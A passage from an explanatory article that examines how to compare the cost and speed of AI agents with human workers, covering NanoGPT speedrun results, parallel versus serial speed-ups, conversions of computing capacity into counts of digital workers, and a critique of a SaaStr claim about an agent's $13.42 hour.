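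The measure fails if an agent's returns no longer diminish faster than a person's. Suppose an agent improves the company's program by 1 percent for every $900, however much the company spends. It is then cheaper at every budget than a person who costs $1,000 for the same improvement, so the horizon is infinite. If the agent costs $1,100 per 1 percent instead, the person is cheaper from the start and the horizon is zero. A small error in measuring either price could therefore move the result from zero to infinity.

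For agents that beat people at every budget, METR suggests comparing what each side spends to reach the same result. A person costs 1.11 times as much as the $900 agent, whether the improvement is 1 percent or 10 percent. A single price ratio describes this agent because its curve has the same shape as the person's and differs only in cost. Until an agent's curve matches a person's in this way, the price ratio has to be reported with the size of the job.

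### Newer models and larger budgets

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the NanoGPT results underwhelming but warned that the newest models could change that. There is now good evidence that they make much more progress on a similar problem. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on another track of the speedrun, where entrants may change the training method and are scored on the number of training steps instead of the time. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result. From a baseline of 3,290 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 got down to 3,018 in three days. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in 8.7 days, which closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record of 2,600.

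Fable 5 still had diminishing returns. It removed 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. But its total was more than twice that of Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's study. Prime Intellect adds that none of the models found a fundamentally new method. The results don't include a human cost per step, so they can't be converted into an expenditure horizon, but they are a good reason not to apply Opus 4.8's $3,300 figure to Fable 5.

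Beating a human record doesn't make an agent cheaper than a person, either. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in May when agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments on the same track. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. The agents used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that would be $42,000 before any charge for the models, enough to pay a researcher $150 an hour for seven weeks.

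OpenAI's data on its own researchers, published in *Research acceleration* in November 2026, cover a wider range of work. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. At $150 an hour, a person's work costs $450 on a three-hour task and $900 on a six-hour task. If a person has to redo every failure, an attempt and its checking are worth at most $207 on the shorter task and $315 on the longer one, an increase of only about half for a task twice as long.

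OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, twice the price of eight hours' work at $150 an hour, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. In a survey about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff, which suggests they value the agents highly. But the questions were about having agents at all, so we can't tell from the answers whether the last $1,000 a day is worth spending.

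METR's small pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a better model adds when people and agents work together. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 was the cheaper way to reach that result if it added less than $540 to the cost of AI and computing. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model saves compared with a person alone.

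## Allowing for speed

The $540 estimate from METR's pilot values the time saved at an hourly wage, but saving time can be worth more than that. A company that beats a rival to market by six months may gain far more than six months' wages, so a faster machine can be the better choice even if it costs more than a person.

A buyer needs to know what is faster, because "speed" can mean the operations a chip performs per second, the tokens a model writes per second, the time a task takes from start to finish, or the rate at which a whole project advances. A large gain in one of these may bring only a small gain in another.

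### Four things called speed

The number of tokens a chip can write per second depends on the model and on how much text it has to read, as well as on the chip's operations per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates what the worldwide stock of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could produce with a model like Kimi K2.6. If each request contained 8,000 tokens to read, the chips could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens to read, they could write only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

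Tokens per second can also measure either a whole machine's output or the output to one user. A rack of 72 chips serving many users at once produces about 400,000 tokens a second in total, and Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35. Adding users raises the total until the chips are fully busy, but slows the reply to each user. Mistaking the rack's total for the speed of a single mind could overstate that speed by a factor of about 11,000.

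Wall-clock time on a task includes running programs, waiting for results and fixing mistakes. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude takes about two hours to find out why thousands of training jobs are crashing, which would normally take two to three days of work. With eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 times faster. But Anthropic chose the example, and a fair comparison needs equally good results from both sides. The agents in the Carnegie Mellon study were much faster than people, but their results weren't as good.

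In a broader sample, METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the staff members. The researcher considered these figures a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. One likely reason is that people give an agent the tasks it is good at, including some they would otherwise have skipped.

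How fast a project advances depends on whether the extra work was worth doing. A programmer may build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but that adds little if nobody wanted it. METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was 1.4- to twofold, depending on the question.

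### Ten times faster or ten times as many

Suppose a proof has ten steps that each take a mathematician a day, and no step can start until the one before it is finished. A machine that thinks ten times as fast finishes the proof in one day, but ten mathematicians working together still need about ten days.

A machine that works ten times as fast as a mathematician can finish ten unrelated proofs in the same time as ten mathematicians. But if the job is to interview ten people for an hour each, the mathematicians finish in an hour and the machine needs ten, unless it can run several copies of itself, because its speed doesn't make the people it interviews talk faster.

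Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, names these two kinds of gain in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold "serial labor acceleration" is as useful to a company as having every employee work four times as fast without AI. A fourfold "parallel labor acceleration" is as useful as having four times as many employees. Redwood considers the parallel kind worth much less.

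In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally. A second factory doubles the output of robots, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and put the pieces together. Copies of one AI model are easier to coordinate than people because they start with the same knowledge, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that two physicists who thought differently, such as Einstein and Bohr, might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein.

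### The part that doesn't get faster

Amdahl's law gives the effect of faster thinking on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 80 of them spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for experiments, deliveries and approvals. If a machine does the thinking 50 times faster, the 80 weeks shrink to 1.6 and the project takes 21.6 weeks:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 50) = 4.6 times faster

Even if the thinking took no time, the project would go only five times faster. A machine that thinks ten times faster cuts the project to 28 weeks, and a further fivefold increase in its speed saves only another 6.4 weeks.

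In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists waits in scientific work that can each last months or years: legal agreements between universities, permission to use protected genetic data, hiring, visas and peer review.

The 4.6 isn't a strict limit, because more thinking can replace some of the waiting. If researchers with a fast machine plan well enough to need only half as many experiments, and the waiting falls to ten weeks, the project takes 11.6 weeks and is 8.6 times faster. This works only if they can predict which experiments are unnecessary, and it doesn't shorten the ones they still have to run, such as a 90-day test of whether a coating rusts.

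### Faster staff and faster progress at Anthropic

Anthropic is the best-documented case of an organisation whose staff use AI for most of their work. The measures of how much faster it has become are very different:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | about 4 times |
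| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | about 12 times |
| Yearly growth in the models' benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times |

Anthropic, which published the first two figures, says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggests several reasons why eight times as much code might not mean eight times as much research. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, or staff may write extra code because it's fun. AI may also speed people up more than 20-fold on code they would never have written without it, and that code may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as their normal code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a review of an economic study of coding tools, similarly describes gains on individual tasks shrinking on the way to a finished product.

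The last two figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as reported by The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They cover different periods. The 12-fold estimate is for staff using the newest internal model, while the 1.9-fold figure is an average over a year in which staff mostly had weaker models.

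But even a true 12-fold gain in working speed would speed up AI progress by less than 12 times, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Redwood's rough formula for the speed of research is labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If staff work four times as fast with the same computers, research speeds up about 2.15 times. Redwood attributes only two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up about 1.75 times. If staff work 12 times as fast, the same calculation gives a roughly threefold speed-up in overall progress. Redwood is unsure of the exponents, and changing them greatly alters the results.

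METR's result is also uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, and that it attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. That implies AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check the result properly because the company removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much".

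### How fast does a person think?

A claim that a machine thinks 50 times as fast as a person requires a figure for how fast people think. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed. That implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second, or 600 a minute. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute in its estimate of how many digital workers AI companies could run. With that figure, Dean's machine would think 79 times as fast as a person. With the speed of ordinary speech, roughly 150 words a minute, it would think 200 times as fast.

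Words are a poor unit for measuring thought, so more careful measurement wouldn't fix this. People do much of their thinking without words, as when a mechanic pictures how a part will turn. Their speed also depends on how hard the problem is. A mathematician can read a page of a newspaper in a minute or two and then spend a week on one line of a proof.

A model's words are also a poor unit of thought, because they include false starts and repeated checks. A small model usually writes faster than a large one without being a better thinker. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in that time. If GPT-5 wrote 100 tokens a second, it would be "thinking" 12 times as fast as the person, but it would take between 17 minutes and 2.8 hours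 to do the task. For translation, by contrast, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

Measuring wall-clock time on a stated task avoids all these problems. Words per minute is useful mainly for machines that nobody has built yet, since they can't be timed on a task.

### A million copies at 50 times human speed

Dean projects that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would produce as many words as 50 million people. The detailed tables in the same forecast instead list 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second, which comes to less than 40 percent as many words. Anyone quoting the projection should therefore say which version they are using.

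The company could also choose a different mix of copies and speed. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's stored connection strengths from memory, but it can use one reading for many copies at once, so serving a large batch produces the most text overall. The company can make each copy faster by serving fewer at a time and spreading the model over several chips, but the same hardware then produces less text. Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 specialised chips of the kind he expects in 2027. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures, including the 600 words a minute they imply for a person.

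| Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Speed compared with a person | Copies × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 45 | 3.4 times | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 101 times | 101,000 |

Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the company's total output by more than 90 percent. The 440,000 slow copies are better for answering customers' questions, which can be answered independently, but the 1,000 fast ones are better for a long chain of reasoning.

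Research is somewhere in between. Suppose progress is proportional to the speed of each researcher but rises only with the 0.4 power of their number. Then 440 times as many copies make progress 11 times as fast, less than the 30-fold gain from speed, so the fast group wins. With a power of 0.7, the extra copies make progress 71 times as fast, and the large group wins. The two groups tie at a power of about 0.56. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided up. He suggests testing this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time.

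Because of these limits, estimates of overall progress are much lower than the number of copies multiplied by their speed. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. Multiplying gives the equivalent of ten million researchers, but its best guess is that AI progress would be about 20 times faster. That guess rests on intuition about an imaginary company, so it is only a rough guide.

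### 10,000 agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is a real example of many copies working at once. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

The figure of 880,000 is probably higher than the agents' actual running time, because the 88 hours in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) start when the first agents were launched, and the company moved others over from different problems partway through. The 88 hours don't include the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra spent turning the proof into a form that a computer could check.

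The conversion to person-years has a bigger problem, because it assumes that an agent does as much in an hour as a mathematician. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and other ways of converting those into human time give very different answers:

| Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|
| One agent-hour equals one person-hour | 440 |
| A person thinks at 600 words a minute | about 1,350 |
| A person thinks at 380 words a minute | about 2,140 |
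| An hour of human work takes 100,000 to a million tokens, as for GPT-5 on software tasks | 65 to 650 |

We can't tell from any of these figures how many mathematicians could have solved the problem. It had been open for roughly 90 years, so there is no human time to compare with. Hiring 440 mathematicians for a year might have produced nothing, while one with the right idea might have needed only a few years. No number of mathematicians could have been sure of finishing in 88 hours, since they would have needed time to read and build on each other's work.

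The agents also had help that the count leaves out. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They gave the agents a solution to a related problem, the Euler equations, which nearly 100 other agents had found in about 50 hours. They also passed useful ideas between groups. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed the approach of applying a smooth outside force to the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were using this approach, and Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

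OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. At $150 an hour, that would pay 50 mathematicians for a year. A funder could reasonably compare the two options, but would have to judge how likely the mathematicians were to succeed and how much having the answer in four days was worth.

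## Converting computing capacity into a number of workers

The Navier–Stokes calculations converted one project's tokens into person-years. An analyst can use similar arithmetic to convert all of a company's computing capacity into a number of workers. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million people.

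The interval is so wide partly because nobody knows how many tokens make up a day's work, and estimates differ by a factor of more than 30.

### How many tokens OpenAI could produce

Denain and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, estimated GPT-5's daily output in two ways. One starts with the hardware:

1. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s. It used around 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models, and the rest for training and experiments.
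2. At 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, the 480,000 chips perform about 10^25 operations a day.
3. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion of its stored connection strengths for each token, at two operations each, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations.
4. Dividing the second figure by the third gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other estimate starts with customer use. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would handle about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for other companies' software that uses OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion.

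The combined median was 19 trillion tokens a day. The two methods agree, but the hardware range is so wide that it would also have included a customer figure half as large or five times as large.

Epoch AI also checked the result against Google, whose models reportedly processed around 35 trillion tokens a day. This check gives only limited support, because that total may include text the models read as well as text they wrote. In its 2026 article on a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI judged that a newer Google total very likely included both. If the older total did too, Google's output was far below 35 trillion tokens a day.

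By the customer estimate, people were already using all 20 trillion tokens, so OpenAI couldn't have put 7 million digital workers on other jobs without cutting off most of its customers.

### From tokens to people

The simplest conversion uses thinking speed. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

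Another conversion uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens on these tasks for each hour the work would take a person, so an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, the computing capacity is equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

A third method doesn't use tokens and instead divides the number of operations the hardware performs by the number a brain performs. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, a brain performs about 9 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10^25 operations are enough to run roughly 100,000 brains for a day.

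The last column below divides the 10^25 operations by the number of workers and by the seconds each one works, to put all three conversions in the same unit.

| Conversion | Workers | Computing power for each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 80 million | 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| METR's tasks | 2.4 to 24 million | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s |
| Brain | 100,000 | 10^15 FLOP/s |

Epoch AI says the brain-based figure is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times the brain-based figure of 100,000. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, and the article's subtitle says "tens of millions". The ratio and the subtitle may both be left over from an earlier draft, though that is a guess.

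The factor of 70 arises partly because the brain calculation assumes a worker who thinks for 24 hours a day, while the other two assume eight. With eight-hour days, the hardware could run about 350,000 brains, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20. Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would give between 3,500 and 35 million workers.

### Why the conversions disagree

The conversion based on thinking speed assumes that one of GPT-5's tokens is worth as much as one of a person's, but Meta's use of AI is a reason to doubt this. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Epoch AI estimates that the models wrote around a million of them per employee per day. At 240,000 tokens to a day's work, each employee would have had the help of four extra workers, and Meta would have been getting the work of more than 400,000 people in total, which is hard to believe.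 If the conversion is based on METR's tasks instead, each employee had the help of between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter workers, which is at least possible.

The METR conversion is better because it starts from finished work, but it covers only software tasks that a program can check. It also leaves out failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work. If half of GPT-5's attempts fail, the same number of tokens is equivalent to half as many workers. If a person has to spend 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of work, 7 million digital workers need 1.75 million human checkers.

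The brain conversion assumes that a machine needs as much computing as a brain does, whatever the job. A person debugging a program is also seeing, hearing, sitting upright and remembering things unrelated to the program. GPT-5 does none of this while it debugs, so it may well need less computing. The brain figure might be more accurate for a machine that had to do everything a person can.

Denain and colleagues combined the two token conversions because they didn't know how many human tokens equal one of GPT-5's. Their median of 7 million is almost exactly at the geometric midpoint of the METR range, so thinking speed seems to have had little effect on it. The estimate depends mostly on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for one kind of programming task.

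### Counting workers on the world's chips

Milkweed's *Compute as People* converted computing capacity into labour through prices. In METR's data, about $80 of model use did the work of 13 human hours, or roughly $6 per human hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about $12 an hour, so Milkweed concluded that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert work. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million people. Milkweed put that at about 1 percent of the world's billion knowledge workers, even if AI could do all their tasks.

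The number of workers depends heavily on the rental price of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its hardware grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. That is roughly $2 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that price, $6 pays for three hours on an H100, and 4 million chips replace only 1.3 million workers. The true number of workers is somewhat higher, because the $6 also includes the AI company's profit.

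*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on the personal website 01.me, defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It assumes that the world has 6 million H200 chips, that 60 percent of them run models, and that each group of eight chips supports 15 agents after allowing for spare capacity. The total is about 6.8 million digital employees.

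As a check, 01.me divides the AI industry's $90 billion of yearly revenue by the price of an employee's tokens, $864 a month for a typical leading model, and gets 8.7 million. This result and the one based on chips are in different units, although they look close. The revenue figure is a number of employees working 160 hours a month, while the chip figure is a number of agents running at the same moment. Running day and night, the same chips could support about 29 million employees on 40-hour weeks. The number of chips may also be too low, since Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, and the H200 is the same processor with more memory.

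Milkweed's figure has the same problem. Doing eight million hours of work every hour, including nights and weekends, would take 34 million people working 40-hour weeks, or 3.4 percent of knowledge workers.

### Estimates for newer hardware

OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 1.7 million by the end of 2025. If the number of workers it could run grew in proportion, OpenAI could have run about 11 million, up from 7 million. This assumes that the share of chips used to run models and the amount of computing needed for an hour's work stayed the same.

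The amount of text each agent has to read can matter more than the number of chips. Epoch AI puts capacity at 20 billion tokens a second for short requests and 500 million for long ones. If each worker uses 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day, that would support 216 million to 2.2 billion workers on short requests, but only 5 to 54 million on long ones. The range for long requests is probably the better guide for programming agents.

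Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips, so they used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips companies could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on leading models. Running all 168 hours of the week, each agent would work 4.2 times as long as an employee with a 40-hour week, so together the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

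The table gives all four estimates in the same units, but the first two count an hour of work as what a person gets done in an hour, while the last two count it as an hour of an agent's running time.

| Estimate | Hardware | Hours of work supplied each hour | Equivalent people on 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's, autumn 2025 | 2.3 million | 10 million |
| Milkweed | The world's, end of 2024 | 8 million | 34 million |
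| 01.me | The world's, early 2026 | 6.8 million | 29 million |
| Li and Bye | Made from memory shipped 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 700 million |

Counting running time is risky because an agent can run all day and get nothing right. NVIDIA describes a benchmark that replays recorded programming sessions and counts how many a system can handle while keeping each above a set speed. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* states that such tests measure speed, capacity and cost, and that a separate test is needed to check whether the agent does the task correctly.

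By this measure, a company could expand its workforce at least elevenfold by switching to a cheaper model, even if that model failed most of its tasks. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound.

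### Workers who can do only part of the job

Denain and colleagues say that their 7 million AI workers couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people, because AI can't do all the tasks those jobs contain. The best models still couldn't do all of them in November 2026.

Extra computing capacity has no value once the machines have done all the work they can do. Suppose agents can do a tenth of the work of America's 100 million knowledge workers, or the work of 10 million people. If the amount of work stays the same, employers have no use for the other 130 million workers' worth of capacity in Li and Bye's lowest estimate.

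But the amount of work probably wouldn't stay the same, because companies would commission research and software they couldn't afford before. Denain and colleagues expect AI to take on a growing share of tasks, and suggest that their method will then give a lower bound on its economic impact, since AI will also do things no person can. That could be right, but it is a prediction about future models and doesn't show that today's agents can do all of a worker's job.

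### A million copies of one worker

An employer who hires a million people gets a million different sets of mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

This matters most when an organisation relies on second opinions. Suppose *n* forecasters each estimate next year's sales, all equally accurate, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Their average is as good as the average of

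*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth ten.

Shared errors matter less when each copy of a model has a separate task, such as sorting its own pile of invoices. Even then, a model that misreads European dates will make the same mistake in every pile. But someone who finds the mistake can correct it in every copy at once, whereas a manager with a thousand clerks would have to retrain them all.

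Extra workers also tend to add less when they join the same project. The leading AI companies together have around 10,000 employees, so 7 million digital workers would be 700 times as many. Under Redwood Research's rough formula, that increase would make research about 37 times as fast if computing for experiments stayed the same. Nobody has tested such a formula over so large a change, and the 700-fold figure is right only if the agents can do everything a researcher does.

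### Learning and responsibility

METR's human times come from people who are more like new hires than experienced employees. A bookkeeper who has spent a year with one firm's accounts, for example, knows which suppliers send late invoices and which customers dispute them. If an experienced employee works twice as fast as a newcomer, 7 million digital workers as fast as newcomers would do the work of 3.5 million experienced employees.

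Denain and colleagues think AI could eventually have the advantage here, because millions of copies could learn from their work and share what they learned. This depends on a kind of memory that GPT-5 appears to have lacked, since it scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-ability test.

Responsibility is harder to copy. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose their licence, and the client is paying partly for someone who bears that risk. If an engineer can properly check four designs a day, a hundred agents that each produce four designs a day need a hundred engineers to check their work. Adding agents without adding engineers only increases the number of unchecked designs.

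### Prices would not stay where they are

Analysts often estimate the value of digital workers by multiplying their number by a current wage. This works when one company replaces ten people, but adding 140 million digital workers would change the wage itself, so the current wage can't be used to value them.

Suppose American employers pay 100 million knowledge workers $50 an hour, agents add the work of 140 million more, and total spending stays the same. The price of an hour of this work then falls to about $21. Valuing the new workers at $50 an hour would overstate their value by a factor of 2.4. If employers spent more because the work was cheaper, the price would fall less.

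The price of the machine could move in the opposite direction. Epoch AI put the cost of an hour's software work at $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. This gap gives AI companies and their customers good reason to bid more for chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year. Epoch AI also reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. More efficient models can still make a given task cheaper, but the price of using the best models may rise.

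Li and Bye's revenue figures show how far prices might have to fall. If a fifth of the computing in their main estimate served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if they kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows much faster, there will be a glut, and prices will fall or agents will sit idle.

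Because of these changes, nobody should attach a fixed wage or machine price to a claim about hundreds of millions of workers, although the changes don't affect the number of hours that agents could work.

### Why analysts still make these counts

Even a very rough count can be useful when the numbers it is compared with are much larger or smaller. The top of Denain and colleagues' range is 750 times the bottom, but the whole range is above the 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies and below the world's billion knowledge workers. So in 2025 OpenAI's hardware could have run far more agents than the field had researchers, but not enough to replace the world's office workers, however capable the models were. Milkweed used the same reasoning to explain why AI's economic effects were still small. The models' limited abilities would also explain this, so the count shows only that hardware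 would have limited those effects even if the models had been more capable.

Counts can also show growth more reliably than they show levels. If a method makes the number of workers ten times too high in both 2025 and 2026, it still gives the right growth rate. But growth also depends on what is counted. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting agents therefore shows a faster-growing workforce than converting raw computing power into a number of human brains.

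The error may also change from year to year. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), notes that Epoch AI's figure of 4.6-fold yearly growth in total AI chip capacity is a calculated potential. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's new GB300 chip delivered about half the expected output. If older chips came closer to their expected output, the true growth was less than 4.6-fold.

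Forecasts of this growth can differ widely even when their starting estimates are nearly the same. Milkweed and 01.me both started with enough computing to match about 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers, but Milkweed projected 100 percent in 2027 and 01.me in 2030. Milkweed assumed that running costs would fall at least tenfold a year and that all the savings would go into more workers. 01.me assumed that until 2028 developers would spend the savings on making each worker more capable. 01.me's assumption fits the recent past better, since the cost of running leading models has been rising even as the price of any given level of performance falls.

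## Checking a published claim step by step

Counts of digital workers start from claims about single tasks, such as how much computing an hour of programming takes, and any error in those claims carries through to the total. Eight questions catch most of the errors:

1. What exactly was the task?
2. How good did the result have to be, and who judged it?
3. Which people does the claim compare the machine with, and under what conditions did they work?
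4. Which model did the work, with what harness, instructions and budget?
5. Which costs does the claim include for the machine, and which for the person?
6. When did the work take place, and at what prices?
7. What happened to the failures, including other tasks that the machine tried without success?
8. How far does the claim go beyond what anyone tested?

Few published claims come with answers to all eight questions. A missing answer matters only if it could change the conclusion, which a reader can often check by trying the best and worst plausible values.

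### An agent's hour for $13.42

In July 2026 SaaStr, which runs conferences and a website for software company founders, reported that its "AI VP of Marketing", an agent called 10K, had worked for 61 minutes at a cost of $13.42. That is less than California's minimum wage of $16.90 an hour. SaaStr put the full cost of a human vice president of marketing at about $145 an hour, and concluded that a person would cost at least ten times as much and get much less done.

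The agent took 125 actions, read 2,463 lines, added 652 and deleted 168. SaaStr describes the session as engineering work that its chief AI officer did with a leading model. That sounds more like programming than running a marketing department, so the agent should probably be compared with a programmer. A company wouldn't have hired a minimum-wage worker for this job.

Counts of actions and lines measure activity. An agent that writes a bad function and then rewrites it takes more actions than one that gets it right the first time. SaaStr doesn't report whether the 652 lines worked or whether it kept them. It mentions "the 10% the agent gets wrong", but doesn't say what the 10 percent refers to or what the mistakes cost.

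A bigger problem is that SaaStr compares an hour of the agent's running time with an hour of a person's pay. It would be more useful to compare the agent's cost with what a person would charge for the same result. That depends on how long the person would take, which SaaStr doesn't estimate, but we can easily calculate how long they would have to take to cost as much as the agent. The calculations below use $145 an hour for everyone involved.

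| What the session cost | Total | The agent was cheaper if a person alone would have needed more than |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only | $13.42 | 6 minutes |
| The agent and 15 minutes of someone's time to direct and check it | about $50 | 21 minutes |
| The agent and someone working with it throughout | about $161 | 67 minutes |

Hardly anyone could write 652 useful lines in six minutes, and 21 minutes would be very fast too. So if the lines were useful and the agent needed little supervision, it probably saved money. If the chief AI officer worked on the session throughout, any saving depends on whether the officer and the agent together were faster than a person alone, and SaaStr has no evidence on that.

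SaaStr also wrote that at $13.42 an hour the agent could run around the clock for less than one junior salary. Running it for all 8,760 hours in a year would cost about $118,000, more than three times a full-time salary at California's minimum wage.

The company's actual bills are far lower. It paid $94.51 to run 10K for a month, which would cover only seven hours at the rate of the $13.42 session. SaaStr explains that everyday jobs, such as drafting a post or ranking articles, use small, cheap models and stored data. The monthly bill therefore mostly covers easier work than the agent did in the session. A reader who combines the low monthly bill with the skill of the expensive model will overestimate what the money buys.

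SaaStr concedes that $13.42 is not the full cost. The figure is good evidence that one session with a leading model cost less than an hour of work at California's minimum wage. It isn't evidence of what it would cost to replace a vice president, or even to finish the job.

### Nine minutes against 8 to 160 hours

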